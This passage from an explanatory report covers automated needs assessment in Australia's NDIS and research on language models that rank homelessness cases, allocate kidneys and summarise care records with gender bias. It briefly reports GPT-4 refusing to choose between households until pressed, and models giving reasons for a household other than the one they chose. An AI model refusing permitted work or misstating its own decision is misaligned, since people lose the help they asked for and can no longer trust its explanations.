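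The agency replied, in Lyons's *'Nightmare scenario for disabled people'* (2025), that participants would keep their right to go to the tribunal, which could order a replacement assessment. George Taleporos, who chairs the campaign group Every Australian Counts, objected that accountability is lost if only the NDIA can reassess a plan after a tribunal has found a fault in it. He has a point, particularly when the fault is in the formula, because the new assessment would go through the same formula.

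In the year to June 2025, people brought the tribunal 7,132 new cases against NDIA decisions, 76% more than the year before, and the decision changed in 73% of cases. As with the corrected budgets in Idaho, that rate can't be applied to everyone's plan, but it is high for a system that is about to limit how outsiders can change decisions. The government was still developing the planning rules when it postponed the start, so it could yet give delegates or the tribunal more power.

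### Which changes are already law

Parliament passed a separate package of NDIS changes on 19 August 2026, and the governor-general signed it the next day. Some participants will lose money under this law before the new formula starts, so people could easily blame the formula for cuts that a minister made.

| Date | Change | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | Lower budgets for two types of support when the NDIA creates or reassesses a plan | A decision by the minister under the new law |
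| 1 February 2027 | The same reductions when the NDIA renews a plan | The same decision |
| 1 April 2027 | New framework planning begins, in stages | The I-CAN assessment and the budget method |
| 1 January 2028 | A standard test of functional capacity for access to the scheme | A threshold that the government has yet to set |

The NDIA's *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* identifies the two types of support as social, economic and community participation, and improved daily living skills. Help with eating, dressing, using the toilet and taking medication is exempt, as are many other supports. Mark Butler, the minister, said average spending would fall from about $31,000 to about $26,000, a drop of 16%. He seems to have meant spending on social and community support only, because $11.9 billion divided among the 368,692 people who receive most of it is about $32,000 each.

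These cuts also depend on the value judgement that help with washing should take priority over help with going to choir practice. Many people would agree, but someone who can get washed and dressed and then has nowhere to go might not. At least everyone can see who made this judgement, which is harder when it is built into the weights of a formula. But the reduction isn't a reviewable decision, so people can't challenge it as wrong in their own case.

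The Grattan Institute, a think tank, warned that people in supported housing would lose five times as much as others, because their budgets for social and community support are more than five times as large. The government later let people with high needs apply for more money if they receive 24-hour support and have at least $215,030 in their plan for certain kinds of help. The extra money is meant to keep that 24-hour care in place and may not pay for the outings they lose.

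The law also lets the NDIA's chief executive use computer programs to make some decisions. As introduced, the bill covered payment claims and the approval of plans under the existing system, and it let the minister add other decisions, possibly including those in new framework planning. This is hard to reconcile with the promise that people will always approve plans. In their University of Technology Sydney submission, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) pointed out that nothing in the bill required ordinary staff to oversee the programs.

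They also objected that the bill expressly allowed computers to exercise discretion, which as far as they knew no Australian law had done before. Under the bill, only the chief executive personally could replace a computer's wrong decision with a better one. Brennan and colleagues expected long delays and thought that few wrong decisions would reach the chief executive, which seems likely in a scheme with more than 770,000 participants. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) lists one later change to the automation clauses. The chief executive must now publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, which gives people some warning but very little time to test a formula.

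### Functional capacity as an entry test

The test planned for January 2028 will determine who can join or stay in the scheme, while I-CAN will help determine how much support participants get. The NDIS has always required a "substantially reduced" functional capacity, which roughly means what a person can do in everyday life, but the law did not define it, and the agency has used lists of diagnoses as a shortcut. Butler plans to replace the lists with a standard assessment, which could be fairer to someone who has severe difficulties but an unlisted diagnosis.

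Functional capacity is hard to measure because it depends partly on where and how a person lives. The Parliamentary Library quotes a World Health Organization definition that includes a person's environment and what they "have reason to value". If two men have identical spinal injuries, but one lives in a building with a lift and the other lives up three flights of stairs, only the first can easily get to the shops. A standard test has to specify whether it measures a person's abilities alone or what they can do in the place where they live.

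It also has to specify what help he can use. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) explains that people can use glasses, hearing aids or a walking stick during the assessment if they ordinarily use them. That is sensible for glasses, but a woman who can reach her bathroom with a stick, slowly and in pain, might count as able to reach it. Under the English rules described earlier, she would count as unable if the pain was significant. The Australian government is setting up an expert group to advise on the threshold.

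Butler has already said that he expects around 600,000 people to be in the scheme by the end of the decade, based on his initial modelling. That is about 174,000 fewer than in March 2026. Without the changes, the number would grow to well over 900,000. Governments have to estimate what a policy will cost, and some of the people affected may get help elsewhere, since federal and state governments have agreed to spend up to $10 billion on other disability services over five years. But the expert group will choose a threshold after the minister has published a target, and it may feel pressure to choose a threshold that meets the target.

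### What I-CAN was built to measure

I-CAN is much older than the plan to use it for NDIS budgets. The Centre for Disability Studies, which developed it, dates the first version to 2002 and the sixth to 2022 in *About the I-CAN*. Arnold, Riches and colleagues (2009) explain in *The I-CAN* that researchers first developed it for people with developmental disabilities and were by then trying it in mental health and rehabilitation. It classifies the support a person needs, which isn't the same as what they can do. A man with a brain injury may be physically able to cook but never eat unless someone prompts him. A test of physical ability would understate his need for support, so I-CAN is a better starting point for a budget.

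There is some good evidence that it classifies people well. A 2014 study, *I-CAN*, compared version 4.2's results with the clinical judgement of experts. The researchers developed an algorithm to sort people by level of support need, then checked it on a separate sample. In 49 people, agreement with the experts was 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Related questions also gave consistent results in data from 186 people, with good scores of 0.73 to 0.91.

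However, the study doesn't show that I-CAN can set the right budget, because the experts judged how much support people needed, not what that support would cost. The NDIA will also use a later version, and its *New tool to deliver simpler pathway to disability supports* announced that the agency would modify this version with the developers to fit the scheme. In September, *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported that the funding algorithm still had not been validated or approved by Australia's medical devices regulator. A budget formula clearly needs validation, though whether it needs a medical regulator's approval is debatable.

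The interviewers may have different professional backgrounds too. The Centre for Disability Studies usually requires I-CAN assessors to be clinicians, nurses or similar professionals. Lee said that a background in allied health, such as occupational therapy, would be "highly desirable but not mandatory" for the NDIA's assessors. Training may make up for the difference, but researchers would have to check by having two assessors with different backgrounds interview the same people.

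Several disability groups have asked for tests like these. The Australian Autism Alliance's *Fast Facts* (2025) welcomed a trial of a single tool but declined to endorse I-CAN for autistic people until there was evidence that it worked for them. AFDO (2025), a federation of disability organisations, asked for pilots and an evaluation independent of the NDIA before any full rollout. The government could also publish the complete formula and let outsiders run example cases through it, as happened in Missouri before anyone there lost care.

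### People whose needs are hard to score

Tom, a hypothetical man with multiple sclerosis, needs 10 hours of help in a good week and 40 in a bad one. One week in four is bad, so he needs an average of 17.5 hours a week. If the assessor meets him in a good week and treats it as typical, he will get only 10. If the report gets the average right, he could do quite well under the new system, because he can save money from good weeks in the flexible part of his budget and spend it in bad ones. Arkansas's fixed weekly hours offered no obvious way to do this. But Tom would have to find a care worker at short notice, and he could run short if he has more relapses than expected. He can ask for a full reassessment only if a change is significant and ongoing, though he can request a short-term variation to his plan.

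The developers intend I-CAN to cover psychosocial disabilities, which arise from mental health conditions, but an interview may fail to reveal the needs of people who have them. A man with psychosis may believe that he needs no help, or refuse to talk to an official. His psychiatrist could give a more accurate account, but a senior manager told NDIA staff that they would not have to consider independent medical evidence from participants. The agency has since said that it may ask some people with complex needs for reports from the professionals who treat them. The man's case then depends on whether the assessor realises that a report is necessary.

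Harley McAlister, 26, has juvenile Huntington's disease, a rare inherited condition that gradually takes away movement, speech and thought and is eventually fatal. A small validation study is unlikely to include anyone like him, so good average results would show little about how the formula works for him. His needs will also grow, and under the new law the NDIA has 90 days to decide whether to reassess a plan. In Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS*, his mother Katherine asks for a person to check every funding cut. She describes the new system as an AI bot that makes decisions, which goes beyond what the government has announced. Her request makes sense either way, but the check would help Harley only if the reviewer could change the result.

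### The government's case and the Robodebt comparison

The government has good reasons to want a new system. It wants people with similar needs to get similar budgets, and an independent review of the NDIS in 2023 recommended a more consistent way of assessing need. At present, participants often have to buy reports from therapists and doctors to support their case, which presumably favours those who can afford good ones. *I Cannot With This I-CAN Plan*, by Common Ground Disability, reports that Rebecca Falkingham, then the agency's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in February 2025 that her staff could not properly read the 280-page reports they received. A shorter standard assessment would save participants money and might get more careful attention.

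Participants would also see more of the evidence. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Step 2. The support needs assessment* (2026), no formal report currently sets out the information behind a person's budget, but the new system would create one. This is an improvement, because Priya could find a false statement about herself and challenge it. She would still need the budget method to work out how much the statement had reduced her budget.

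Australia's governments also want to slow growth in NDIS spending to 5 or 6% a year. Spending grew by 22% in 2022–23 and by 11.3% in the year to March 2026. If rising costs eroded political support for the scheme, that would not help Priya either. But saving money is a separate aim from consistency, and a formula can treat everyone alike and still give them all too little support.

Critics often compare the plan with Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that the Australian government used in the late 2010s to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The software spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, correctly reporting that she now earned nothing. The software would treat her as having earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when she was on benefits, and the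 government could demand money back. It would then be largely up to her to prove that she didn't owe it.

Georgia van Toorn, a political sociologist at UNSW Sydney, said in a statement published by Medianet (2025) that the planning changes would lead to the next Robodebt, though she has also welcomed the general move towards assessing needs. The resemblance is strongest for people like Tom. A calculation that assumes a steady year can go badly wrong for someone whose year isn't steady, and under both Robodebt and the new planning system, the person affected has to notice the mistake and fight it. But Robodebt had no proper legal basis, whereas Parliament has passed laws to support the new system. If the budget rules are valid and the NDIA follows them, a budget could be far too small and still be lawful, which would make it harder to challenge than a Robodebt demand.

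Brennan and colleagues point to a closer precedent in Australian aged care, where a tool introduced in July 2024 determines funding packages and human assessors must accept its results. By March 2026, people had requested 834 reviews, and demand for advocacy services had risen by 50%. These figures don't show how often the tool was wrong, because they don't include how many people it had assessed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, began investigating the tool in 2026.

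## Experiments in which language models decide who is helped first

An LLM can rank people without anyone first choosing weights, as somebody had to for the formulas used in Arkansas and Australia. A manager with a long waiting list could paste in two case records and ask which person to see first. Researchers have tested this mainly on records from homelessness services in the United States. These services differ from adult social care, but many American communities already use a standard score to decide which homeless people to help first, so researchers can compare a model's ranking with an established one.

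The score comes from the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a questionnaire that staff with little training can use. Its questions include where the person usually sleeps and whether anyone has attacked them since they became homeless. The answers earn points, and a total of 8 or more puts a single adult in the highest priority band. More than a thousand communities in North America have used it. Critics say it is biased against some groups and oversimplifies people's needs, and it has fallen out of favour, so its scores serve as a point of comparison rather than as correct answers.

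### Ten pairs of households

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs on two tasks. The first used ten pairs of household profiles from St. Louis, Missouri, with details such as family size, income and disability. For each pair, the model had to assign one household to an emergency shelter and the other to transitional housing, which lasts longer and includes a caseworker's support. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were each given every question ten times. In an earlier experiment, 458 people recruited online had judged the same pairs.

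The prompt stated that transitional housing was scarce and that providers decide according to need and resources, but it didn't specify whether to favour the household in most trouble or the one that would benefit most.

In one version, the models saw only a prediction of how likely each household was to need homelessness services again within two years. Seven of the eight models favoured the lower-risk household, presumably because the housing was more likely to work. GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always chose the higher-risk one. The choice is much the same as the one between Omar, who would gain more from ten hours of care, and Ruth, who needs them more. A service that upgraded from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the same company's GPT-4 could have reversed its priorities without anyone deciding to.

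When given only the household details, a model usually gave the same answer each time it was shown the same pair, but it might favour need in one pair and likely benefit in the next. The human volunteers did much the same. GPT-4 at first refused to choose, on the grounds that it wasn't qualified, but the researchers kept asking until it did. A busy manager could also keep asking until the model chose, though the refusal was arguably the better answer.

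### Ranking everyone

The second task was closer to real work. Pokharel and colleagues used questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people whom St. Louis services had assessed between 2021 and 2024. The records were confidential, so the researchers used only models they could run on their own computers. These were small versions of models from Meta (Llama) and the Chinese company DeepSeek, much weaker than the best models even then.

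LLMs are unreliable when they rank a long list at once, so the researchers had each model compare two households at a time, using about 40% of all possible pairs. A program then combined the answers into one list. It works like an endless walk from household to household, where each step tends to lead to a household that won a comparison. Households rank higher the more time the walk spends at them, so a win over a household that often wins counts for more.

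Each model did this twice. The table shows how closely its lists matched each other and how closely they matched two scores that St. Louis used. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The ranges cover the three groups of people.

| A model's list compared with | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Its own list from the other run | 0.13 to 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.48 |
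| The VI-SPDAT score | −0.20 to −0.07 | 0.04 to 0.22 |
| A score for medical frailty | −0.03 to 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.16 |

The most damaging result is in the first row, where the correlation between the two lists is 0.13. A family near the top of one list could be almost anywhere on the other. The model, the records and the question were the same both times, so a difference in values can't explain the mismatch.

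The low agreement with the VI-SPDAT is harder to interpret, because the researchers took each win to mean that the model judged the household more vulnerable, while the prompt asked which household to prioritise for housing. A model that favoured households likely to benefit more would tend to put less vulnerable households first and so disagree with the score. That might partly explain Llama's negative correlations, although they were weak and its lists were unstable.

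The researchers also looked at which answers affected the rankings. Sleeping in a car had small but opposite effects in Llama's first and second rankings of single adults. Some unanswered questions also affected the order, although a blank may mean only that the person was tired or the assessor was in a hurry.

The records also show who later received intensive housing help, so the researchers could compare the lists with caseworkers' decisions. Given a random pair of single adults, one who got this help and one who didn't, the VI-SPDAT ranked the one who got it higher about 69% of the time, Llama 62% and DeepSeek 51 or 52%. Chance would give 50%. For families and young people, neither the VI-SPDAT nor the models got above 57%.

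Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the models predict caseworkers' decisions less well than the scores do, but the evidence is thin. It rests mainly on the VI-SPDAT's result for single adults, only 68 of whom received the help, and Llama did slightly better than the frailty score in that group. The caseworkers' decisions also depended on what housing was available. The researchers don't report how well Llama's lists matched DeepSeek's, so the best evidence that models differ comes from the ten pairs.

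### Three people and no possible list

Comparing people in pairs can cause trouble even when every answer is reasonable. Suppose Ann, Bill and Cara are waiting for home care. A manager decides that in any pair, the person who is worse off on at least two of three measures should go first.

| | Risk of falling | Time spent alone | Time on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Highest | Lowest | Middle |
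| Bill | Middle | Highest | Lowest |
| Cara | Lowest | Middle | Highest |

Ann goes before Bill because she is more likely to fall and has waited longer. Bill goes before Cara because he is more likely to fall and spends more time alone. But Cara goes before Ann because she spends more time alone and has waited longer.

No list can match all three choices, because whoever is at the top is ahead of someone who should go before them. Cara should go before Ann, Ann before Bill, and Bill before Cara. Scores don't help either, since Ann's would have to be higher than Bill's, Bill's higher than Cara's, and Cara's higher than Ann's.

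Software will still produce a list. If it never compares Cara with Ann, the order is Ann, Bill, Cara. If it skips the comparison of Ann with Bill, the order is Bill, Cara, Ann, and if it skips Bill with Cara, the order is Cara, Ann, Bill. Anyone can come first or last depending on which comparison is missing, and the St. Louis rankings left out about 60% of the comparisons.

### Measuring consistency

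Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, used circles like this one to test LLMs. The models again compared two households at a time. The researchers then looked at groups of three in which the model had compared every pair, and counted how many formed a circle. From this they calculated a coefficient of consistency, written ζ (zeta), which statisticians introduced in 1940:

ζ = 1 − (number of circles ÷ largest possible number of circles)

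A ζ of 1 means there are no circles. In a large group, at most about a quarter of all threes can be circular, which is also roughly the share you would get by tossing a coin for every pair. So ζ is close to 1 minus four times the share of threes that are circular. If 5% are circular, ζ is about 0.8.

The second measure, Kendall's τ (tau), compares the lists from two runs. It is the share of pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If the lists agree on 95 pairs out of 100, τ is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90.

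A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it shuffled the households at random and answered every question from that order, its answers would never be circular, but reshuffling for the next run would produce a different list. If it gave the same circular answers in every run, its lists could match perfectly.

The researchers tested small versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen on the St. Louis records and on data from 500 hospital emergency department patients. The table gives the results for two of the four groups.

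| Model | Families, ζ | Families, τ | Young people, ζ | Young people, τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Qwen | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Llama had the fewest circles in all four groups. Qwen had the most repeatable lists in all four, but in two of them its lead was about 0.001, too small to matter. Qwen's ranking of families is the clearest example of how a stable list can hide contradictions. Two runs agreed on more than 96% of pairs, but about 5% of sets of three families were circular. At that rate, comparing all 698 families with one another would have produced about 2.9 million circles.

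In the real records, the share of circles stayed about the same as the group grew. In a standard statistical model of such comparisons, circles occur mainly among people whose needs are nearly equal, where the order matters less, and they become rarer as the group grows. The difference suggests that the contradictions in the real records weren't confined to people with nearly equal needs.

The lists were also far more repeatable than in the 2025 study. The same version of Llama, on the same records, had a correlation between runs of 0.13 to 0.25 in the first study and a τ of 0.88 to 0.92 in the second. τ is usually the lower of the two measures for the same pair of lists, so the change of measure does not explain the improvement. For the second study, the researchers rewrote the prompt several times to get consistent answers, asked for a short reason with each answer, and kept the randomness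 setting low. Much of the instability in the first study therefore probably came from how the researchers used the model.

Unlike the old prompt, the new one defined the more vulnerable household as the one more likely to need homelessness services again within two years *even if it gets help now*. Of two women who sleep in their cars, one might be in danger every night but able to manage well in a flat of her own, while the other is safer but would probably lose the flat. Under this definition the second woman is more vulnerable, and many people would disagree. The definition therefore contained a moral judgement, although the prompt told the model not to rely on any.

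Sometimes a model named one household as its choice but gave reasons for choosing the other. The researchers used a second LLM to determine which household the first had chosen. A caseworker who checked only the explanation could approve the recommendation without noticing that it was for the other household.

Pokharel and colleagues suggest a small test before anyone relies on such a ranking. The model compares all 435 pairs from 30 representative cases, and the tester counts the circles. If there are many, more comparisons won't fix the problem. If there are few but the lists still change from run to run, more comparisons should help. Neither measure would detect a model that consistently put men ahead of women. A tester could check for that by changing only the person's gender and seeing whether the answer changes.

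### Error or a different value judgement?

When a model disagrees with people about who should be helped first, some of its mistakes can be identified even if nobody knows the right order. The model may misread the record, change its answer when nothing else has changed, or break a rule in its instructions. Llama's unstable rankings in 2025 were errors of this kind. But when seven models favoured the household with the lower risk, they broke no rule in the prompt. US federal policy requires homelessness services to consider vulnerability, but the prompt did not include that requirement.

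Measuring accuracy, meaning how often the model's answer matches the correct one, does not settle the matter, because the obvious sources of correct answers disagree with each other. A model that copied the VI-SPDAT exactly would match that score perfectly. But if you compared a family that caseworkers had helped with one they hadn't, the model would have ranked the first family higher only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

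Caseworkers' decisions aren't clearly the right standard for testing a model either. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models the typical decision in homelessness services and treats departures from it as discretion, for example when a caseworker gives scarce transitional housing to someone who would normally get a shelter place. An earlier study, which Pokharel and colleagues cite, found that such departures sometimes favoured less vulnerable households that stood to gain more. Some of these decisions may have been mistakes and others good judgement, but a test against the typical decision would count them all as mistakes.

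Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine LLMs 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney, and compared their answers with people's. They note that such questions often have no single correct answer. People went against the majority in 17% of their answers, but the eight models in that comparison gave a minority answer only 0.2 to 6% of the time. The models also rarely chose a coin toss when they had the option. Someone who saw only a model's answer would have little idea that people disagreed.

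But it isn't clear that a model should vary as people do. If 70% of people would put Ruth first, a model could match them by choosing her in 70% of runs. Whether Omar got help would then depend on when someone ran the model, which is the fault Pokharel and colleagues were trying to detect. For an actual decision, a stable recommendation seems better, accompanied by a note on how divided people are.

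A later test offers better evidence that some disagreements are about values. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. In their main scenarios, one of two kidney patients had drunk heavily, smoked, used drugs or eaten badly. People and models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour almost equally, averaging 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. But most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models mostly chose at random and judged it unfair to decide based on behaviour.

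The models apparently understood the situation as people do, so this doesn't seem to be a failure of comprehension. Extended reasoning generally brought their judgements of responsibility closer to people's, but if anything it made them more likely to choose at random. It is reasonable to think that sick people shouldn't lose treatment because of their habits, and the majority may be wrong about this.

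In the 2025 kidney experiment, the models generally favoured lighter drinkers and rarely chose the coin toss, so the later result does not show a settled moral view that every LLM holds. The later experiment used a different set of models, and its additional questions about blame and fairness may have made them more cautious. A manager who asked a model about a heavy drinker could get opposite advice depending on the model or the wording.

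Some ways of ordering people are still worse than others. Ranking them by surname, for example, would be consistent but plainly unfair. Testers can usefully measure whether a model follows a rule, such as putting the people in most danger first, but only after a public body has chosen that rule. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) instead scores LLMs separately on how efficiently and how equally they distribute resources, which at least makes the trade-off between the two visible.

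### What caseworkers would hand over

In *Automate, Assist, Avoid*, Drobotowicz, Ylipulli and colleagues (2026) studied caseworkers at a Finnish public institution, breaking their decisions into smaller tasks and considering which ones an LLM could help with. They argue that a decision is a process with several parts, which vary a good deal between settings. It therefore makes more sense to ask about AI's role in each part than to ask whether AI should "decide cases".

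Staff views on automation seem to depend on the kind of work they do. In the master's thesis *Front-Line Public Servants' Values and Perceptions of Process Automation in Administrative Decision-Making*, Huynh (2025) found that benefits staff were open to more automation, while social services staff wanted it to assist them, not replace them. This is plausible, since benefit payments often depend on income and household size, while support plans can rarely be worked out from such simple facts.

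Paperwork is the task most often suggested for AI assistance. *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025) drew on workshops with 27 practitioners and later sessions with 24. The practitioners saw uses for generative AI in documentation, assessment and supervision, but they also saw risks. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a Canadian child welfare agency that worried it was keeping some families involved for too long. They found that an LLM could help track whether case notes showed progress towards a family's goals, but it failed on cases that called for professional judgement, which were the ones where staff would have wanted help. So caseworkers may welcome an early warning about a difficult case and still want to decide it themselves.

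Paperwork is also hard to separate from judgement. Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen (2025), in *Detective Work and Invisible Assessments*, observed front-line offices of Norway's welfare service and found that caseworkers already use discretion when they gather and interpret information. One caseworker might look in Ruth's fridge and another might not, and an LLM that later ranks her has only what the caseworker recorded.

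### From housing to home care

The correlations from St. Louis don't apply to adult social care. They come from American questionnaires, small models and decisions about housing places, which a household either gets or doesn't. An English council can divide hours of care between people and must support everyone who is eligible, so a ranking would mostly affect how long someone waits. That can still matter a great deal, because some waits last many months.

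The models are also out of date. Those in both ranking studies had 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and an office could buy far more capable ones by late 2026. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the St. Louis rankings with such models. More capable models would probably misread fewer records and give fewer contradictory answers, but an office that kept its records on its own computers for confidentiality might still use a small one.

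A circle like the one involving Ann, Bill and Cara can arise in any service that compares people on several measures. A council could run the 30-case check on its own waiting list. Unanswered questions could have a worse effect in social care, because someone with dementia or a learning disability may leave many blank.

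## The London test of gender bias in summaries of care records

A busy manager may read only an LLM's summary of a care record before deciding how soon to act, so the summary can affect priorities without ranking anyone. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE), tested whether such summaries describe the same needs differently for men and women. The study used four language models and the records of 617 older people from a London council. Google's Gemma tended to describe men's health problems more directly than women's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference.

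Rickman used a paired test, in which two inputs differ in only one characteristic, so that a tester can trace a consistent difference in the output to that characteristic. Comparing summaries of real men with summaries of real women wouldn't isolate the effect of gender, because the women might be older or have different illnesses.

### Swapping the gender

1. Rickman collected "pen portraits", passages in which social workers had described a person's needs at an assessment. The council's records covered 3,046 people between 2010 and 2020, and 2,030 portraits had at least 200 words.
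2. Rickman removed near-duplicates, portraits of more than 500 words (which overloaded the computer), and any that would describe a different situation if the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence.
3. Llama 3 copied out each portrait with the spelling corrected, then rewrote the copy with the gender changed. "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "lady" became "gentleman", while the age, illnesses and home stayed the same.
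4. A program compared the two versions and rejected the pair if the number of sentences, or of words in each sentence, didn't match. That left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women.
5. Four models summarised both versions. Gemma and Llama 3 dated from 2024, while Google's T5 and Meta's BART dated from 2019 and served as a comparison. Each model worked at six maximum lengths, from 50 tokens (words or parts of words) to no limit.

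Each portrait therefore produced 48 summaries, for a total of 29,616. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), gives 29,616 as the number of *pairs*, and news reports repeated this, but the correct number is 14,808.

The check in step 4 would miss a rewrite that changed "frail" to "weak". But Llama 3's summaries of the same pairs showed no gender difference, which would be surprising if the two versions had described systematically different needs. A more serious limit is that the test can't detect bias already in the records. If social workers had written less about women's pain than men's, both versions would have the same omission.

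The standard behind the test is counterfactual fairness. For any given record, it requires that

P(summary, if the person is a woman) = P(the same summary, if the person is a man)

for every possible summary. Because an LLM's wording varies by chance, two different summaries don't by themselves prove bias.

### An invented pair, and an average over many

Suppose Ruth, the woman from the first example, has a twin brother, Ray, with the same needs. Both records show that the person has fallen twice since March, can't lift a full pan, and takes an hour to wash. A model summarises Ray's record as "He has had two falls and is unable to cook safely. Washing takes him an hour." It summarises Ruth's as "The text describes her care needs. Despite two falls, she washes herself."

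Ruth's summary leaves out the cooking and the hour she takes to wash, though nothing in it is false. Under the eligibility rules, that hour could make her count as unable to wash. A tester who counted words would find "unable" once in Ray's summary and not at all in Ruth's. A program that scores how positive a text sounds might give Ruth's summary 0.60 and Ray's 0.40.

Here are the scores for that pair and four more, also invented:

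| Pair | Woman's summary | Man's summary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

The average difference across the five pairs is 0.04, but all of it comes from the first pair. With differences as varied as these, chance would typically move the average of five pairs by about 0.05, but the average of 617 pairs by only about 0.004, so an average of 0.04 over 617 pairs would be hard to explain by chance.

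### How positive the summaries sounded

Rickman first compared sentiment, meaning how positive or negative each text sounds. The three programs available to score it could have been biased themselves, so Rickman tested them on the original pairs before using them on any summaries. Rickman dropped one program because it gave different scores to men and women with identical needs, and kept SiEBERT and Regard, which did not.

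A regression then estimated the average effect of gender for each model, allowing for differences between records and summary lengths. Gemma's summaries of women scored higher on both measures, by 0.042 on SiEBERT and 0.007 on Regard, on scales from 0 to 1. SiEBERT labels each sentence positive or negative, so this means about four more sentences in every hundred were labelled positive for women. A more positive summary may not help a woman, because a sentence about managing well sounds more positive than one about dementia but gives a council less reason to provide care.

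In an earlier working paper, Rickman also checked whether a few unusual records had produced the result by drawing 1,000 new samples from the 617 records and repeating the analysis on each. The gender difference in Gemma's summaries was statistically significant in all 1,000 samples on SiEBERT and in 962 on Regard. For Llama 3 the numbers were 40 and 32, about what chance alone would produce. The results for BART and T5 varied with the method.

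The differences are small, though, and the two programs' scores for how positive the summaries were barely correlated (0.09). SiEBERT's makers trained it partly on reviews and tweets, and neither program was trained on care records. The words used in the summaries are better evidence than these scores.

### Which words the models used

For the second comparison, Rickman made lists of words about physical health, mental health and appearance, plus a list of subjective words such as "rude", and counted how often each model used them for men and for women. Rickman then used a chi-squared test to check whether the counts for men and women differed by more than chance would usually produce. Gemma used physical health words 15,065 times for men and 14,391 times for women, a difference of about 5%. The difference for mental health words was 8%. Llama 3 used physical health words almost equally often,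 13,618 times for men and 13,696 times for women.

The third comparison tested each word separately. With thousands of words tested, some would look gendered by chance, so Rickman applied a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. A word also had to pass a regression that compared its use within the same record. Gemma had 34 words that passed both tests, including the six below, while Llama 3 had none.

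| Word in Gemma's summaries | Times used for women | Times used for men |
|---|---|---|
| disabled | 1 | 18 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| able | 689 | 848 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |

News reports focused on the first three words. The contrast for "disabled" is striking, but Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, so the word was rare even for men. "Unable" appeared about 10 times per hundred summaries of men and 7 times per hundred of women. "Able" was also more common for men. Gemma tended to state what a man could or couldn't do, rather than simply describing him as helpless, and to begin a woman's summary by describing the document, as in Ruth's invented example.

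One pair of summaries concerns an 84-year-old living alone. Gemma described the man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". It wrote of the woman, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care."

Both summaries could be accurate, in which case the man's leaves out that he can look after himself and the woman's leaves out that nobody is helping her. A paired test shows that two summaries differ, but not which is closer to the record. Rickman therefore searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had made up a diagnosis. So when a man's summary named an illness and the woman's didn't, the model had usually left it out of hers. But "complex" isn't a diagnosis, and Gemma may sometimes have added it to a man's summary without any basis in the record.

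Unlike Gemma, BART used forms of "disable" more often for women, with 18 uses for women and none for men. In one pair of summaries, it added a sentence saying that the woman kept making unwise decisions about her care, but didn't add it for the man. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, too few uses for the difference to be statistically significant. Rickman points out that even one such sentence could affect how a professional treats the woman. A council couldn't correct for this bias by telling staff to take women's summaries more seriously, because the direction of the bias depends on the model.

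### Separating gender from chance

Many later tests count how often a model's decision changes when the person's gender is changed. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) show in *Instability Floors* that these counts can mislead, because a model's decisions can vary even when the case stays the same. They gave a medical AI agent the same invented cases ten times each, and its decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

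A real bias can barely raise the number of answers that change when the person's gender is swapped. Suppose a model marks a case as urgent 60% of the time for a man and 50% of the time for a woman. If you run each version once, the two answers will differ in 50% of pairs. Without bias, if both had the same rate somewhere between 50% and 60%, the answers would still differ in 48 to 50% of pairs. The bias becomes clear when you count the two kinds of disagreement separately, because only the man's case is marked urgent in 30% of pairs and only the woman's in 20%.

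Rickman's comparisons took into account which gender a difference favoured, which is a strength of the study. Random differences are as likely to favour women as men, so they tend to cancel out over hundreds of records.

### From a softer summary to fewer hours

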